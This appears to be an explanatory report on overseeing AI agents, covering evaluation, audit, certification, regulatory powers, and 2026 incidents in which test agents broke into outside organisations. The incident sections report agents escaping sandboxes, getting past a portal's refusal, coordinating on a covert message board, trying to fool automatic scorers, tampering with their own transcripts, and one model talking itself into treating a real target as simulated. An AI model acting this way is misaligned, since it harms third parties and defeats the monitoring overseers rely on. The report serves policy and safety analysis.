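# Independent oversight, technical standards and verifiable behavioural constraints for AI agents

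## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to oversee one?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program that generates text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot that answers a question about baggage fees leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, whereas an agent that rebooks a passenger changes a record in the airline's database and may charge a card or send an email, often without anyone checking the individual steps. Businesses use agents for customer service, programming, accounting and recruitment. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it does and keeping it within limits, and can be done by anyone from the engineers who built it to government inspectors. Oversight became more pressing in 2026, when several agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

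The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent", so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by function. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls on outside software, completes intermediate steps without a person's approval for each one, changes its surroundings and adjusts its plan based on the results. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter test to decide which products to include in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 agents. A product qualified only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own (requests to outside software, such as to read a file or send a payment) and could write to a computer as well as read from it. They excluded single-purpose products, so an airline's booking agent would not appear in the index, although it works in much the same way.

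### How an agent works

The booking agent is a convenient example because researchers have tested models in that role since *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which the model must book, change, cancel and refund flights under the airline's written policy. In the later *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read from the database and six that write to it. The tool list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes looking up a reservation, cancelling it, sending the customer a certificate and transferring the case to a human. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the benchmark's software gives the model the policy as plain text, copied word for word into the standing instructions at the start of every conversation.

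Suppose a customer writes that she wants to cancel tomorrow's flight and get her money back.

1. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, joins the instructions, the list of tools and her message into one text and runs the model on it.
2. The model produces either a message to the customer or a tool call. Here it produces a call to look up the reservation.
3. The scaffolding carries out the call, using whatever credentials the airline has issued to the agent. The database returns the fare class and the date of purchase.
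4. The scaffolding adds that result to the running history, which acts as the agent's memory, and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. The model produces a question ("Shall I cancel?"), then after her answer a call to cancel, then a refund. The loop stops when the model closes the conversation or passes it to a human.

Barres and colleagues formalise this. The state *s* has two parts, the world (the database) and the history (every message, call and result so far). An action *a* is either a message or a tool call, and a transition function *T* maps the current state and action to a new state and an observation *o*: *T*(*s*, *a*) = (*s*′, *o*). A message adds to the history. A call to a tool that writes to the database also changes the world, which is why *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that actions with side effects need stronger constraints than text does.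 The agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their inputs and results.

The model in this loop produces text and has no direct access to the database. Other software acts on that text, using permissions that people have granted. Those permissions can be much broader than the model's instructions. For example, a policy may forbid refunds on the cheapest fares while the credentials allow refunds on any fare.

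### Who builds agents and who runs them

A developer trains the model or builds the agent. A deployer puts the agent into use and is responsible for that use. The airline is the deployer of the booking agent, which may well have two developers, one that trained the model and another that sells the agent software. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects, with separate duties for the companies responsible for each.

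Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on one of three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, regardless of who sells the product. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms on which customers build their own agents. On one of these, HubSpot's Breeze, the platform company cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. People help design the agents, but on several of these platforms a deployed agent can start work when an email arrives or a record changes, and finish without anyone stepping in.

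Figures on how many organisations use agents are weak. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "At least experimenting" can mean a pilot in one office, and the survey is more than a year old. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The survey is good evidence that interest in agents is wide, but we can infer little from it about how much work agents do unattended.

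### Why a test of the model is not enough

The harm a model can do depends on what surrounds it. If the booking agent can only read reservations, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer or leak someone's travel plans. If it can also cancel and refund bookings, it can strand passengers and lose money. If it can browse the web as well, a stranger can plant text on a page that the model then treats as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they studied. And if the customer sends her own agent to negotiate, the outcome depends on both agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists such interaction among the features that set agents apart, since interacting agents can behave in ways nobody could predict from either one alone.

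Barres and colleagues tested models on technical-support tasks in two arrangements. In the first, the agent held all the tools. In the second, a simulated customer held some of them, and the agent had to talk the customer through the repair. Success fell by around 20% in the second arrangement. The experiment measures competence, not safety, but it shows that a model's score in one setting may not carry over to another.

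*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to examine a single component and draw a conclusion about the whole system. Public rules and company practice both allow this error. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act's most significant response to the performance problems of agents applies to the underlying models, by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run evaluations and adversarial tests. Only four of the 30 products in the Index had a published safety report specific to the agent.

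Testing models is still worthwhile because an improvement to a model benefits every agent that uses it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that relies on another's model or system is fully credible only if someone has audited that model or system too. The airline therefore needs both the model and the agent to be tested, but it can examine only the agent without outside help.

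### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and certification

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable. They name different activities, and different parties can carry them out.

| Activity | When | Who can do it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Before release, and again after changes | Developer, deployer, private testers, state institutes | A measurement under test conditions |
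| Monitoring | While the agent is in use | Deployer; developer, as far as it sees the traffic; outsiders with access to records | Incidents and changes in behaviour |
| Audit | At intervals, or after a major change or incident | A private third party or a public body | A finding on whether a rule or claim held |
| Certification | After an examination, until expiry or a material change | A recognised private body or a state authority | A formal statement that others can rely on |

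An evaluation tests what a model or agent can do or tends to do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes it from a risk assessment, which sets out what might go wrong, while an evaluation tests whether it does, how often and under which conditions. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that testers have to repeat their tests because the same input can produce different outputs by chance or after an update.

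The test must also resemble the job. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends test conditions as close as practical to real use. It does not cover agents, because they raise further problems of reliability, scaffolding and the design of the closed environment in which a test runs. The airline benchmark illustrates the difficulty because a language model plays the customer, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains, and simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% (12% for critical errors) for the simulated customer in the older benchmark's retail tasks, and 16% (6% for critical errors) in their own telecom tasks.

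Monitoring deployed agents can reveal problems that arise under conditions the test environment left out. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems and heard repeated calls for guidance on methods. Developers who took part in the research for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reported a similar need, as they had put many controls in place but lacked ways to validate that these worked after deployment. The data needed for monitoring is sometimes missing too. Of the 30 indexed agents, ten show users a detailed trace of actions, while twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

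Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit needs a rule or claim to check against, whereas a tester can run an evaluation without one. Auditors can use both evaluation results and monitoring logs as evidence.

Certification turns the outcome into a statement that a customer or insurer can rely on without repeating the work. That statement can become outdated, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and manner of deployment it covers, and to lapse or be reviewed when any of these changes materially. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

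A certificate can also cover something different from what its reader assumes. Business platforms in the Index tend to define safety in terms of data security and compliance. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, holds several compliance certifications and has undergone a penetration test (a simulated break-in), but HubSpot publishes neither the test's method nor its results. An airline that read those certificates would learn something about how customer data is protected, but very little about whether the agent refunds the right people.

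### Who checks, against what rule, on what evidence

Any oversight arrangement has to settle these three points, and a weak answer to one can undermine good answers to the others.

People usually demand that assessors be independent. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But independence can refer to an assessor's funding, appointment, access or freedom to publish, and an assessor may have one kind without the others.

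Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, but they consider this rule insufficient because the auditor may still hope for another contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that limit because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that these companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Assessors would then depend less on any one company, though the industry as a whole would still be paying them.

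Who appoints an examiner is a separate question from who pays for the examination. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, draws on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond financial accounts. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the subject matter, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who carries it out. A regulator can commission the work, so the same private firm could examine the same booking agent without being chosen by the airline.

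Outside assessors tend to give up some freedom to publish in exchange for access. Someone with only the public product can publish freely but may miss problems it doesn't reveal, while access to internal records usually requires a contract with the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, these contracts are individually negotiated and confidential, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers describe a more modest role for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents it as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise "where appropriate". Independent expertise is limited because many of the people who know these systems best hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares and let recent employees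 contribute only on narrow technical points. They consider a company's internal audit department too close to the company to give credible assurance. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have an interest in the market they describe, but their conditions would also bind those organisations.

Process rules govern how an organisation works, for example by requiring it to test agents before release, keep logs and report incidents. The AI Act's duty to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols" is a process rule. Behavioural rules, or behavioural constraints, govern what the agent must, may or must not do, for example that it must not cancel a reservation before the customer has confirmed. Complying with one kind of rule does not guarantee complying with the other, since an airline can follow all its process rules while its agent cancels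 reservations without confirmation every day, and an agent might go a year without a breach at a company that never tested it.

Behavioural rules address harm directly, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down, and agents meet situations that their designers did not anticipate. Brundage and colleagues also argue for examining whole organisations because governance and computing hardware can create risk too, even when a company never releases the model. Some behavioural rules also depend on how the organisation is run. For example, a rule to pass disputed refunds to a human achieves nothing if the airline has left the desk unstaffed.

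Which rules anyone can check depends on the evidence available. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores the booking agent, as the original benchmark does, on two conditions: the database must end in exactly the right state, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. A second language model judges whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement does not count towards the score. An agent that cancels a booking first and asks the customer afterwards can therefore earn full marks, provided the customer did want to cancel. Only the full history of messages and tool calls, in order, would reveal the breach. The companies that run the agent and its platform hold that history, so an outside examiner has to obtain it from the companies being examined and find some reason to believe it is complete.

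## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the computer systems of at least five outside organisations without permission. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion on its own. Three others learned of theirs from the company testing the agent, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the fifth when it published its account.

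The Hugging Face case began as a test of how well two OpenAI models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, a closed environment, to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped the sandbox and, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories from 11 to 13 July.

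About three weeks earlier, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some of the information, but the agent got in anyway. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

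Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from another machine. Irregular, a contractor, supplied the test environment, which had an internet connection that neither company knew about. One model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and caused a security company to lose credentials. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

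The dates below come from the companies and, for Medicare, from the Australian government.

| Case | Date of the act | First to notice | Operator knew | Affected party told | Public told | Limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Left a closed test environment and entered production systems |
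| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian prime minister | Opened non-public files after the portal refused access |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Attacked real organisations from a test meant to be offline |

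Google appears to have had a similar case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a news item from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents happened earlier, in April. The item gives no dates for discovery or notification and is weak evidence on its own.

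### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of signals from its security systems, which it uses language models to sort through. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew then that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it or who was running the agent. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

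Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack because it had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack data from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A victim with less computing power or expertise might have been unable to detect the attack or reconstruct it.

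OpenAI learned of the incident from public reports. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Its own investigation began two days later, after an alert about a different attack, in which agents targeted OpenAI's internal systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and on 20 July the two companies shared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI's first public statement, OpenAI (2026), credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the alert, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

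The other discoveries followed from this one. Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's wider review of what it calls misaligned model activity, which turned up the Medicare case in August, also came after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government had not noticed the Medicare case either, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

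Anthropic took about a day to find incidents in 141,006 test runs, which shows that such searches are practical and that the company could have found the April cases in April. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time, or reading them more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### How long it took

Where a company has given only the month of an event, the delay can be worked out only as a range.

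| Case | From the act to the operator's discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party | From the act to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to disclose. A rule requiring companies to report within a set number of days of becoming aware would have covered only the last few days of a delay of about three months or more. To shorten the rest, a rule would have to require companies to look for incidents.

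In the Medicare case, both detection and disclosure were slow. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, since a company that reviews a large volume of agent activity will meet many false alarms, and the intrusion was two months old and fairly harmless. But a company can give warning before it has settled the facts, as OpenAI did when it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, with its investigation barely begun. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed a public-facing mailbox for disclosures and did not contact the government directly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

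An Australian taskforce is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit incidents that involve AI, and will consider whether anyone broke the law. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. The agent may also have visited three other Australian sites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared normal and involved only public information. He described the overall impact as relatively minor.

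The facts also came out gradually, so a single date for public disclosure is misleading. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A week later it added that they had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it first described how the agents had coordinated through a shared message board, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. It published the full sequence of earlier warnings in its technical report of 26 August, five weeks after the first statement.

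### The warnings before the breach

Those warnings went back to the spring. On 8 May an agent that could not complete its task tried to break into an internal package server, which supplies agents with software and was one of the few tools the agent had. Within days agents were leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team observed both kinds of activity around that time. Also on 26 May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face's site using access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this episode to the July attack.

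On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

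Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is right to lead with these missed signals, because the alerts had worked and the people who looked into them let the work continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time, or did not grasp its significance. The on-call staff had known about it since 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier.

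Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets (passwords, keys and similar data) in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight about a known attack, and in June an alert had not been enough. A second change addresses what went wrong more directly. On-call staff previously needed a reason to stop a run. They are now expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

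### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, on terms that allowed the company to redact non-public information. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

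The agents divided up work, assigned one another tasks and asked some to run experiments likely to ruin their own results. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have achieved some of this. A tester who examined one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

The investigators disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said that the models had been after the solutions to the test, and its August report also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick it into passing them. This matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would do little to deter an agent that is looking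 for weaknesses in the scorer.

The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the record. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed (at least 96), some recorded tool calls or results did not match what had happened. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer and did not plan to deceive human readers. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the point. Even a small amount of successful tampering is a serious warning, because checking an agent from its trace requires that the agent cannot interfere with the system that writes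 the trace.

The investigators' figures are estimates. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The history of missed warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's own account, although OpenAI says that outside advisers it engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. The account is embarrassing enough to OpenAI that there is little reason to think the company invented any of it, but it is harder to judge whether it left anything out.

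### When the test causes the harm

All of these cases arose in tests, most of which measured a model's ability to attack computer systems. Developers run such tests before release to find out what a model can do, and they turn safeguards off to measure the model without its filters. They therefore have the least restricted version of a model attack computers, and rely almost entirely on the test environment to contain it.

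Faults in a test can encourage cheating. Of the 898 tasks in the benchmark that OpenAI was using, no model had ever solved 198, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents on harder tasks, and agents with more time to work, were more likely to join in. Checking that every task had a solution would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

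The instructions in Anthropic's tests wrongly told the models that they had no internet connection, so the models had grounds to treat the real companies they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Much of the evidence fits this view, but some does not. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

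Irregular's part in these events complicates the case for outside testing. Irregular, a separate company, had supplied the environment, but its independence did not help catch the error, which arose from a misunderstanding between the two firms about whether the machines were online. Government testers face similar risks. Wijk and colleagues refer to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. If more outside bodies run dangerous tests, more environments will need securing. Anthropic argues that contractors should meet the same standards of monitoring and protection as developers.

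### What this implies for agents in ordinary use

The developers say customers' agents are much safer than the ones in these tests. OpenAI reran its evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software used in its commercial products, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. These claims are plausible, but they come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary.

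The events were also rare in Anthropic's records, where six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate includes only the break-ins the review found in one company's security exercises, so it cannot be applied to a booking agent.

The Medicare case did the least damage but is the most relevant to everyday use. The agent was looking for a figure on the web, a task many customers give agents every day. It had not been told to attack anything, but it treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. The task required the internet, so the agent had no sandbox to escape from. OpenAI has not said which of its commercial safeguards were running at the time, so nobody outside the company can tell how likely a customer's agent would be to do the same.

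A lack of similar reports from customers would be only weak evidence that no similar incidents had occurred. In these tests, the developers held the records themselves and still took from nine days to about three months or more to discover what their agents had done. The records of deployed agents are scattered among many businesses, and some of the products those businesses use offer little or no monitoring.

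## What powers do public authorities have over AI agents?

Public authorities can oversee an AI agent by demanding information about it, testing it, inspecting the records and systems of the companies behind it, ordering those companies to stop, or fining them. Few authorities can do all of this. In August 2026, the European Commission gained most of these powers over the models inside agents. The British and American government bodies that specialise in testing models can test them only if the developer agrees. Much of the supervision of agents in everyday use relies on older laws about consumers, personal data and financial services.

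### The European Union

The AI Act covers agents without naming them. It regulates "AI systems", which it defines by features such as autonomy and influence on physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues show that agents meet every part of this definition. They think the omission is deliberate, because a functional definition does not need rewriting each time the technology changes.

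The duties that the Act imposes for an agent depend on what the agent is used for. Agents that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. An airline's booking agent does not, as long as it plays no part in credit or insurance decisions, so the main duty is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

The high-risk duties address the slow detection seen in 2026. The provider, usually the company that built the agent, must design it to log events automatically, monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee the agent, and suspend use if it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights. However, these duties will not apply to the booking agent, and the EU has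 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Some agents may also be unable to comply with the Act. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet its requirements if the agent's behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act) had published no guidance specifically on agents.

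Who enforces the EU AI Act depends on who built the agent. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, agents whose builder also made the model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other AI systems. For example, the AI Office supervises both OpenAI's model and an agent OpenAI builds on it, but if a start-up uses the same model to build an agent for an airline, a national authority supervises that agent.

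The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents. If the answers are insufficient, it can examine the model itself and, in an extreme case, have it withdrawn or recalled. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

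So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported soon afterwards that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

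Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to those break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, think this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and the EU's internal market suffers.

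The Commission's reading is easier to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The exception for tests in real-world conditions doesn't obviously help, because the Act defines them as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to leave the sandbox. If a court sided with the lawmakers, the Commission could still supervise the finished product but might have no power over the tests that caused the damage.

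Resources also limit what the AI Office can do. It has around 125 staff, and Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, say it needs more. The EU also took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

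The weakness of this position became clear in September 2026, when the institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the US had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology cannot assume any arrangement is permanent. A statute might not have prevented the interruption, since the EU also had to wait for Mythos.

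Regulators with legal powers already cover AI agents on sale. Four of them cooperate in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October they published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes its central point, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The statement creates no new duties, but the regulators warn that they "will not hesitate" to use their powers where they suspect a breach.

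The CMA can back this warning with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. It treats an agent's conduct like an employee's, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026). The FCA warned in November that a company offering regulated financial services through an agent cannot escape regulation by calling itself a technology provider, as CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reported. The FCA will also require the firms it regulates to report significant AI failures and near misses under its existing incident rules, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

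In October the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. The institute is itself a public body, and its tests are meant to protect the public. The ICO had not announced any penalty. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO also asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents, and suggested that deployers register each agent to an owner with a set purpose and permissions. The ICO's guidance is due in spring 2027.

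Meta's personal agent Muse, which can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online, was an early test for British regulators. When it launched in Britain in November, the CMA persuaded Meta to amend its consumer terms, and the ICO obtained a voluntary arrangement for monitoring and reporting, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Both regulators acted quickly and without a new law. But the amended terms don't show how the agent behaves, and the CMA says it will continue to review that. Meta could also presumably leave the voluntary arrangement.

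The government plans to go further by amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the changes would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans give regulators no new powers and place no obligations on AI developers. She adds that the reporting duty might fall only on victims, such as operators of essential services. The 2026 break-ins support her objection, because most of the affected organisations did not know they had been broken into until a developer told them.

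### The United States

The US federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST. Like its British counterpart, the centre works by agreement with developers and cannot block a release or punish anyone. The Trump administration has also finalised a voluntary framework for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. Members of Congress have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt a model.

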